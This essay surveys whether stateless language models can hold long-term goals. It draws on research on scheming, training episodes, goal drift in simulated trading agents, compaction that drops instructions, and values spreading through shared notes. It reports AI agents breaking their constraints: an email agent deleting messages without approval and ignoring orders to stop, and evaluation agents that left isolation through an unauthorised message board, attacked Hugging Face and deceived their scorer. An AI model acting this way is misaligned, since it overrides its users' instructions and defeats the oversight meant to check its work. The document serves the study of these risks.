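The first premise is true if it means that the model keeps no record of earlier calls. But the weights persist between calls, along with any tendencies the model acquired in training. If those tendencies lead it to favour some outcome in every relevant context, it will favour that outcome in the next call too, without a record of the last one.

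Philosophers distinguish between occurrent beliefs, which are active in someone's mind now, and dispositional ones, which the person has even when thinking about something else. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights hold its dispositional representations and its temporary internal activity holds the occurrent ones. The same distinction applies to desires, since a student who wants to become a doctor still wants this while asleep.

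Notes also persist and return as input. Perrier and Bennett could reply that the notes are not part of the model. That reply would support a conclusion about the model alone, but not one about an agent that consists of the model and its files. As with the marks in the corridor, moving the boundary between the model and its files does not change what the whole system will do.

### Whether a long-term goal requires memory

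Suppose a company wants to convert 500 files to a new format and then switch off an old server. Once an hour, a program calls a language model with the same instruction: convert one file that is still in the old format, or switch off the server if none remain. The model can see the files but has no record of earlier calls. After about three weeks, it switches off the server.

Each call applies the same rule to the current situation, and the files record progress. This works because a memoryless policy can be optimal when the agent sees the whole environment state. If a colleague restores one of the old files on the tenth day, a later call will convert it again, so the system's behaviour is directed at the final outcome.

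Random errors need not prevent this. If each call has a 1% chance of failing to convert its file, the chance that the first 500 calls all succeed is only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. But any file that a call missed is still in the old format, so a later call can convert it. An irreversible error, such as switching off the server too early, would be more serious.

The method fails if the world doesn't record what the objective depends on. Suppose the company instead wants to send each of 500 customers exactly one email, but the model cannot see which emails it has sent. The model is then in the same position as the care robot that could not tell whether its patient had taken a pill.

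The second premise could mean that a long-term goal requires something that keeps favouring the same outcome, or that it requires a memory of having pursued the goal before. A long-term goal does require something that keeps favouring the same outcome, but weights or a repeated instruction can do this, and both persist in the file example. It does not always require a memory of having pursued the goal, and the first premise establishes only that the model lacks such a memory, so the conclusion does not follow.

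### What the sceptic can still say

Statelessness can make long-term goals hard to pursue, even if it does not rule them out. An agent that works from notes may be wrong about what it has already done, or about what its user now wants. Uddin and colleagues tested this with simulated conversations in which users changed their preferences, activities and goals over weeks or months. In the longest version, each user had almost 2,000 conversations, and answering a question required information from an average of 28 of them.

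Their score penalises answers that rely on outdated information:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; P - \lambda(1 - F)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the share of required facts that the answer includes, $F$ is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and $\lambda$ is the share of criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose an answer should include three facts and leave out two outdated ones. If it includes all three and one outdated one, it scores $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

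Uddin and colleagues found that four language models and six specialised memory systems often reused outdated information, and that the memory systems helped only a little. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. An earlier paper, *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (2025), found that models forgot more as interactions grew longer.

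An agent may also fail to recognise its own notes. If a file reads "we decided to postpone the launch", the model has no memory of writing it and must judge from the text and its surroundings whether to believe it. A model that trusts every note will adopt a goal that an intruder has planted, but it must trust some notes to continue its own projects. Orseau and Ring showed with forged memories that checking whether a record fits an agent's usual behaviour catches only some forgeries.

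The sceptic can also still point out that the same weights can support very different behaviour. A model may try to win at chess in one conversation and try to let a child win in another. So the fact that the weights last does not show that they contain a lasting goal. To show that, we would need to find an outcome that the model favours across many contexts.

### Three meanings of "long-term"

A goal can concern the distant future, last for a long time, or take many steps to achieve. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the other two:

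| Case | Concerns the distant future | Lasts a long time | Takes many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single reply, a model recommends a tree that will give the most shade in 2126 | Yes | No | No |
| For two years, a model tries to label each incoming email correctly as spam or not | No | Yes | No |
| An agent makes 300 edits and test runs in ten minutes to fix a bug | No | No | Yes |

A model that keeps no state between calls can still recommend the tree, because that takes only one call. The spam filter needs stable weights or a stable instruction, but no record of earlier emails. The agent fixing the bug needs access to the current code, and it will probably waste time without a record of what it has tried.

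Worries about power-seeking AI systems mostly concern goals about what happens after the current task. A user can give a model such a goal in its context. Whether the model would have one without being told to depends on its training.

### Training episodes

In reinforcement learning, developers usually divide training into episodes, such as one game of chess or one conversation. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a natural unit the intuitive episode. It may differ from the incentivized episode, which is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about the results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the weights.

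Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues. Each day, an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Giving every day would earn 10 a day from the second day on, while taking every day would earn 1. But on any particular day, taking earns 1 more than giving.

Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a method that makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward, learned to take. For them, the incentivized episode was one day. Some agents trained with Q-learning gave about 90% of the time, even though their algorithm was set to ignore rewards on later days. During a long run of giving, the algorithm counts the reward of 10 that results from giving the day before towards the value of giving today, so it overestimates the value of giving. A developer who assumed that each day was a separate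 episode would have misjudged what this algorithm encouraged.

Notes can play the same role as the gift of 10. Suppose an agent works on a project in two sessions and can spend part of the first writing notes for the second. If developers score each session separately, a policy-gradient method will tend to discourage writing notes, because it takes time from the first session's work. If they score both sessions by the finished project, the method will tend to reinforce writing useful notes.

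Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode can therefore include many separate calls to the model. It can also be shorter than a single transcript, for example if a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes.

Redwood Research also describes an agent that cares only about the reward credited to its current action. If an episode gives a single reward at the end, every action is credited with that reward, so this agent normally behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. A series of calls could therefore cooperate over many steps even if the goal in each call were only that call's own reward.

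### How training might produce goals beyond the episode

Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it concerns results after the incentivized episode ends. Training can produce such a goal without directly rewarding it. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible in that time, or as many as possible ever, and it may earn the same reward with either goal.

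One reason to expect the broader goal is that goals do not naturally come with time limits. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes might still care about an unsolved problem after the five minutes are up. A model may also measure time differently from its developers. It might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens, neither of which corresponds to a fixed number of hours. This seems especially relevant to a stateless model, which cannot tell how long ago the last call was unless the text shows it.

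Developers may also encourage long-term goals deliberately. A company might want a model to maximise its profits over many years, and so reward decisions that human judges expect to be profitable in the long run. If the judges are accurate enough, a model that really wants long-term profit could earn the most reward.

Carlsmith's greatest concern is a model that already understands how its training works. If it has a goal that extends beyond the episode, it might perform well to avoid modification and gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Many goals would give a model this reason to perform well, so training might produce one by chance. Training might even push a model towards such a goal because scheming improves its performance.

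There are also reasons to expect that training won't produce long-term goals. Results after a training episode don't directly affect the weights, and training penalises a model that sacrifices reward now for something later. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends a five-minute episode writing to the world about the importance of a maths problem, because this makes a solution more likely within the next century. The model would score badly, so training would discourage this.

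Developers can make such tests on purpose. For instance, they can offer an agent fewer coins now in exchange for more coins after the episode, and then train it to refuse. This works best before the model understands its training, because a scheming model that understands it could refuse the offer to hide its goal.

Training also changes weights in small steps. It could turn a model with short-term goals into a schemer because scheming scores well, but generally only if there were a path on which each small change improved the score. Carlsmith is unsure whether such paths exist.

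Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and has trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thought shorter training tasks might reduce the risk.

### Longer training tasks

Developers have since moved towards longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that can work on its own for very long periods and discussed actions that unfold over hours, days or weeks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer. Keeping to a goal over many steps therefore seems to depend partly on how well a model uses its context, which training can improve.

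A model's runs in use can differ in length from its training episodes. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that developers would probably use reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". Shah expects this to produce, by default, a model that seeks a high score within that period. Taking over the world would make sense only for a model with much longer-term goals. Shah accepts that deceptive behaviour learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, but he does not think this is the most likely result.

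Extending the episode from five minutes to a month allows training to reward plans that take weeks, but it creates no direct pressure to care about the following century. A goal that stays within a month-long episode may already be long-term in the ordinary sense. Redwood Research points out that an AI system might also treat its entire period of use as one episode, which would give it much more time to gain power for the sake of reward, even without a goal that extends beyond the episode.

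### Desires stored as text

Some philosophers look for an agent's desires outside the model. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. Their main examples are the characters Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. A program stores each character's experiences as sentences, selects the important ones, and prompts the model to plan the character's day.

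One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave this goal to the model along with a summary of recent events. The character then invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent desires something when its memory contains a sentence saying so. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner meets this condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it also has desires on most other leading theories. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience, such as the view that we desire only what we are disposed to take pleasure in.

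The stored sentence only partly explains the desire. It would have no effect if the program never passed it to the model, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might ignore a sentence expressing a desire to poison the guests. The desire is better understood as a property of the sentence, the program and the weights together. Such a system can keep a goal for years, although the model starts afresh with every call.

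In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider it a safety advantage that people can read the goals written in an agent's files. But reading the files would not reveal a goal that training had put only in the weights.

### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the characters in a dialogue from the system that produces them, which it calls a simulator. A character can act as though it has goals, but the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. If a user tricks a polite chatbot into making threats, the system has switched to a different character rather than revealed a hidden agenda.

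On this account, a character's goal lasts as long as the text that sustains the character. If a program saves the text and sends it to the model again a year later, the character can resume its plans.

Shanahan and colleagues admit that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the system can affect the world, for example by sending emails. A character that spends three weeks converting files has the same effects as an agent that "really" wants to convert them. The distinction still helps predict what happens when the context changes. A new role should remove a goal that belongs to the character, but it will not remove one that the weights favour in every role.

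Whether the simulator is as neutral as Shanahan and colleagues suggest is also an empirical question. Their account fits a model that has learned only to continue human text. Later training that rewards results could bias the weights towards some outcomes whichever character the model is playing, as people debating beyond-episode goals assume.

### What best explains a chatbot's behaviour

On Dennett's interpretationist view of goals, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that this does not require consciousness or even intelligence. The view does not require any particular internal mechanism either, so statelessness does not directly rule out having goals.

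Goldstein and Levinstein find some support for this view in agents that write software. These agents divide a large task into smaller ones, test their work and try again when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that they want to satisfy the user's request. But Goldstein and Levinstein also see reasons for doubt. Users set the goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and behaviour seems to come from a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

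The lack of memory depends on how people build the agent, and it no longer applies to agents that keep lasting notes. The objection that users set the goals also seems weak, since an employee can sincerely want to finish a project that a manager assigned. The mixture of influences is a more serious problem, because if a small change of wording replaces one apparent goal with another, neither goal explains much of the agent's behavior.

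Goldstein and Levinstein discuss two replies to this problem of instability. The first is that each session creates a new agent, so an agent playing chess today has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. Such an agent could care about the year 2126, but it could not keep any goal after its session ended. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. The model would then keep this goal as long as its weights stayed the same, although each conversation would give it a new and mostly short-term way to pursue it.

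In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject such accounts. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. An interpretationist would answer that intentions are whatever best explains a speaker's behaviour, so the two sides also disagree about what an intention is.

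Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and propose testing a model on the same strategic game under many different prompts to measure whether its plans remain coherent. If it keeps pursuing the same result when the wording and the role change, a lasting goal becomes a better explanation. If its aims change with every prompt, we can predict its behaviour better by reading the prompt.

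## How long contexts and added memory change the goals of language model agents

Most language model agents receive their goal as text at the start of the context, in a system prompt that a developer or user writes. The context then fills with the agent's actions, the results of its tools and messages from other people. The weights don't change during a task, so if the agent's aims shift, something in this growing text must have shifted them.

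### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. The agents manage a simulated investment fund, and the system prompt gives each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent reads prices and news and can buy or sell stocks. Some stocks are profitable but have high emissions, and the others are the reverse, so the agent cannot pursue profit and low emissions at once.

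In the first test, the agent spent 30 quarters under pressure to adopt the other goal, though no one told it to change its goal. It read news of rival funds doing better, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. After it departed from its goal, it also read news praising the fund's strategy.

To score drift, the researchers compared runs with and without pressure. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal when there is no pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure. The score is

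$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the agent scores 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only described the goal. Final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The agents drifted in both directions, so they were not just reverting to one goal they already preferred. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

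In the second test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, then return to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The temporary phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, and the longest version took up about 91,000 tokens. The researchers scored the next ten quarters, and separately scored the agent's failure to sell the high-emission stocks left over from the temporary phase.

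Even with the stronger prompt, drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters without added pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for failing to sell after the longest phase with added pressure.

### What in the context causes drift

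Arike and colleagues then varied the context to find the cause. In one variation, they cleared it at the end of the temporary phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift no longer grew with the length of the phase. The environment and the written goal had not changed, so the difference came from the agent's record of its own actions.

The length of the record mattered much less than its content. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores were far lower. When they replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of their past actions, though they call the random-string evidence only suggestive.

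Forgetting the old trades made the agents better at pursuing their goal. In principle, extra information cannot make the best available policy worse, because a policy can ignore it. But training had already fixed these models' policies, and those policies did not ignore the old trades.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the agent's position at each quarter:

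$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{invested for the goal} - \text{invested against it}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

An agent scores 0 if all its money is in stocks that fit the goal and 1 if all of it is in stocks that don't. Every newer model stayed at about 0 over 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so a different transcript might have given different results.

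Taking over after a 32-quarter temporary phase was harder still. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0 within ten quarters. Most of the other models named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Both models are stateless, so they could not remember the old prompt. However, their context still contained a record of 15 quarters spent pursuing profit, and they followed that record instead of the new instruction. Their goal effectively depended on the whole context, so changing the sentence that stated it was not enough to change their behaviour.

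How much a transcript matters also depends on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, an agent sorts an emergency room queue. It must put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pressure it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio, but they also mention that models may favour some values over others. An agent that treats the sickest patients first may be following something it learned in training.

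Resistance to drift also depends on more than obedience to the system prompt. When the user's first message openly contradicted the prompt, the Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably when the prompt changed. Qwen3-235B was better at following the prompt in this test but more prone to inherit drift.

### Lost goals and lost competence

The scores do not always distinguish an agent that no longer pursues its goal from one that pursues it badly. On Menon and colleagues' scale, an agent that divides its money evenly between the two kinds of stock scores 0.5, whether it is compromising between two goals or choosing at random. An agent that invests nothing also scores 0.5. In Arike and colleagues' test with random strings, an agent that only copied the strings would get the maximum drift score without pursuing any rival goal.

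As a check, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to name its goal at the end of each run, and the answers broadly matched its behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini often did, and under added pressure it sometimes named the rival goal. This suggests that the drift was more than clumsy trading. The models that inherited drift in the newer study are harder to interpret, because many named the right goal and still failed to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models recovered perfectly in other settings.

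A similar failure can occur when no rival goal is involved. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, kept a ledger for 400 steps, processing a short record and raising a counter by one at each step. The counter stayed correct in all 20 runs. When Serval changed one past entry so that the counter was 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in every run. When a reminder of the true count came before each record, the model corrected the counter within two steps in every run. It inherited an error from its transcript much as the trading agents did, but this does not suggest that it had begun to want a higher number.

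In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tries to measure separately whether an agent abandons its plan and whether it carries the plan out on the wrong object. The agent played simple games while ordinary code stored its plan. Without that store, its score for abandoning the plan rose from 0 to 1, while its score for acting on the wrong object stayed at 0. The distinction is useful, but the result is weak evidence about goals, because the score compares the agent's actions with a plan the agent never saw, and the agent did not complete a level in any of 52 runs.

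A better test would make the two explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose the profitable stocks in the trading simulation became unprofitable. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal should sell them, while one that was only copying its past trades should keep buying them.

### Summaries that drop an instruction

When the context fills up during a long task, many agent programs have a model summarise the work so far, then clear the context and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the result as the agent's new internal state. Information that the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model, even if the program keeps a full record in storage.

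Compaction is therefore a state abstraction. Suppose one user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, while another tells it to delete them. If compaction summarizes both conversations as "the user is clearing out old promotional emails", the model must treat the two users alike.

Something like this may have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the original instruction. Screenshots show the agent starting to clear old emails while Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

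The cause is uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (2026) reports that another user suggested the agent had separate instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she had not yet worked that part out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the explanation to Yue. A lost instruction would not explain why the agent ignored the later commands to stop.

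Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause an agent to break an earlier instruction. They gave an agent an inbox and told it to suggest deletions but delete nothing without approval. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

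Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions suggest that losing the instruction was only part of the problem. In one session, for example, the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting emails.

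Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint. Removing it leaves the main task intact but changes the acceptable ways of doing it. They placed constraints in long conversations and records of agents at work, then summarised these texts by several methods. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Many more survived in shorter contexts, including about 90% in one set of 10,000-token records. The averages come mostly from smaller models, and they include two simpler methods that do not ask a model for a summary and kept almost nothing.

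### Why the task survives and the rule does not

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one, an agent must rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. It may not copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original. The request for a summary explicitly asked the model to keep constraints, yet the number of missing rules grew with each round:

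| Summary | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| First | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

Each summary draws on the one before it, so a rule left out of one summary is usually missing from later ones. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

Compacting more often barely affected how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks, though GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one of the three benchmarks. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover most of what it needs from its own files. The agent can tell from the half-built program what it is building, but not that the internet is off limits.

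The same difference appeared in 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A score based only on the finished product would not reflect most of these losses.

Losing a rule does not by itself make an agent break it. In the program-building task, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the context. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule could even lead to its loss, because an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

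### How reliable stored memories are

Agents can also keep notes that outlast a single task, but the memory systems that Uddin and colleagues tested became less reliable as the simulated conversations accumulated. On questions that required recalling facts, one system, LangMem, fell from 71 out of 100 after a week of conversations to 39 after three months, and another, MemoBase, fell from 44 to 15. On questions that required combining several facts, no system scored above 11 after three months.

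Storing more information also meant storing more outdated information. With all three types of question added together, outdated information lowered the memory systems' scores by an average of 18 points after a week and 29 after three months. The penalty shrank over the same period for language models that read the conversations directly, but only because the older conversations no longer fitted in the context.

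Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong answers of each type. In 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, the system had used a preference the user had since abandoned. All 25 failures to combine facts involved missing memories. The memory systems used GPT-4o mini to write their answers, so a stronger model might do better with the same memories. Training can also improve how a model manages its memory, as Liu and colleagues showed with models they trained to edit their own context.

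An agent working from an old record may keep pursuing a goal that its user gave up months ago, and an observer might mistake this for a preference the agent had developed on its own.

### New beliefs and old values

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) raises a concern about an agent that learns while in use and decides for itself what to remember. The agent might store memories as summaries, as searchable passages, or through further training of its weights. Herd argues that new beliefs can change what an agent effectively values, even if nobody changes the values themselves.

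Suppose an agent values being helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on a problem, it concludes that "people" includes certain animals or AI systems, and stores this conclusion in memory. Its values are worded as before but now require different actions. De Blanc's agent faced a related problem when a new model of the world left its old goal without a clear meaning.

The argument works only if some process selects such beliefs for storage. Herd argues that agents will remember conclusions because they are useful, and that a conclusion is worth remembering only if it changes how the agent acts. Most useful conclusions will only help the agent pursue its existing aims, but it is hard to tell in advance which few will also change what those aims require. An agent that reflects on its stored conclusions might then make its values more consistent and settle on a stable set,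 which Herd says is difficult to predict.

Herd offers little evidence from actual systems. It includes reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but Herd had not checked these reports in detail. ChatGPT's memory feature may have contributed to the chatbots' claims.

In the replies, the writer gwern reported that with a new version of that feature, ChatGPT either knew a fact from another session or did not, and seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. This suggested ordinary text search, and gwern saw no large effect on the model's usefulness. Another user disagreed and felt that the model had come to share their values and interests as its memory filled up.

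If an agent's memory works by search, a stored belief affects only the model calls in which the search finds it. An agent with a stored belief that some AI systems are people might count them as people in one conversation but not in the next. For its values to change lastingly, the search would have to find the belief whenever it is relevant, or further training would have to put the belief into the weights.

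### Values that spread through notes

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes how a rare disposition could become common. In one scenario, many copies of a model share a memory bank. One copy dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally leaves a note urging later copies to do something about it. Some agree and write similar notes. Eventually the aim might become strong and common enough to motivate an attempt to take power from the developer.

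Whether a note spreads depends on how it affects the sessions that read it. Suppose 20 later sessions read a note before someone deletes it, and each has a 10% chance of writing another like it. Each note then leads to two more on average, and the notes multiply. If the chance is 4%, each leads to only 0.8 on average, and they die out. Redwood Research argues that values which favour long-term influence have an advantage because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. Most other values spread only if they happen to be useful or persuasive.

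Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. In the discussion that followed, a critic raised several objections:

- Whatever makes scheming notes easy to find during use would probably also make scheming easy to find in training. If training produced no such values, they are less likely to appear later.
- Notes that take months to pay off go through few rounds of selection, so notes with quicker benefits should outcompete them. Careless work or cheating on tests may therefore spread more easily than a plan to gain power.
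- While memories consist of text and the weights stay fixed, it may be very hard to find any note that turns a well-behaved model into a schemer.

A defender of the argument replied that almost nothing an agent does in a training episode affects the world afterwards, except through changes to its weights, whereas in use its projects continue and later copies can advance or undo its work. An agent that cares about finishing a project then has a reason to influence those copies. The critic accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in use but still doubted that text memories would turn it into scheming. Both sides are reasoning about memory systems that developers have not yet built.

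### Agents that shared a message board

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used an unauthorised message board as a shared record, although they were supposed to work in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, examines in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents then mounted a coordinated attack over several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board within a week, and much of their joint work was meant to deceive the program that scored them.

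The incident is strong evidence about coordination. The agents had separate contexts, but one agent's messages could enter another's context. The board thus served as an external memory for the whole group, and a joint effort could continue for days.

The agents' cooperation is much weaker evidence that they had lasting goals. They had all received similar tasks from the same evaluation, so they had reason to cooperate even if none of them cared about anything beyond its own task. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), an essay by another of the investigators, suggested this explanation. An agent trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator.

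The investigation could not easily have settled which explanation was right. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* pointed out that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity, and apparently could not rerun events with parts removed. Such reruns could help separate the explanations. If agents continued the joint effort after receiving an unrelated task, the original task would no longer explain their cooperation. If they still continued it without the board, the goal could not depend on the messages alone.
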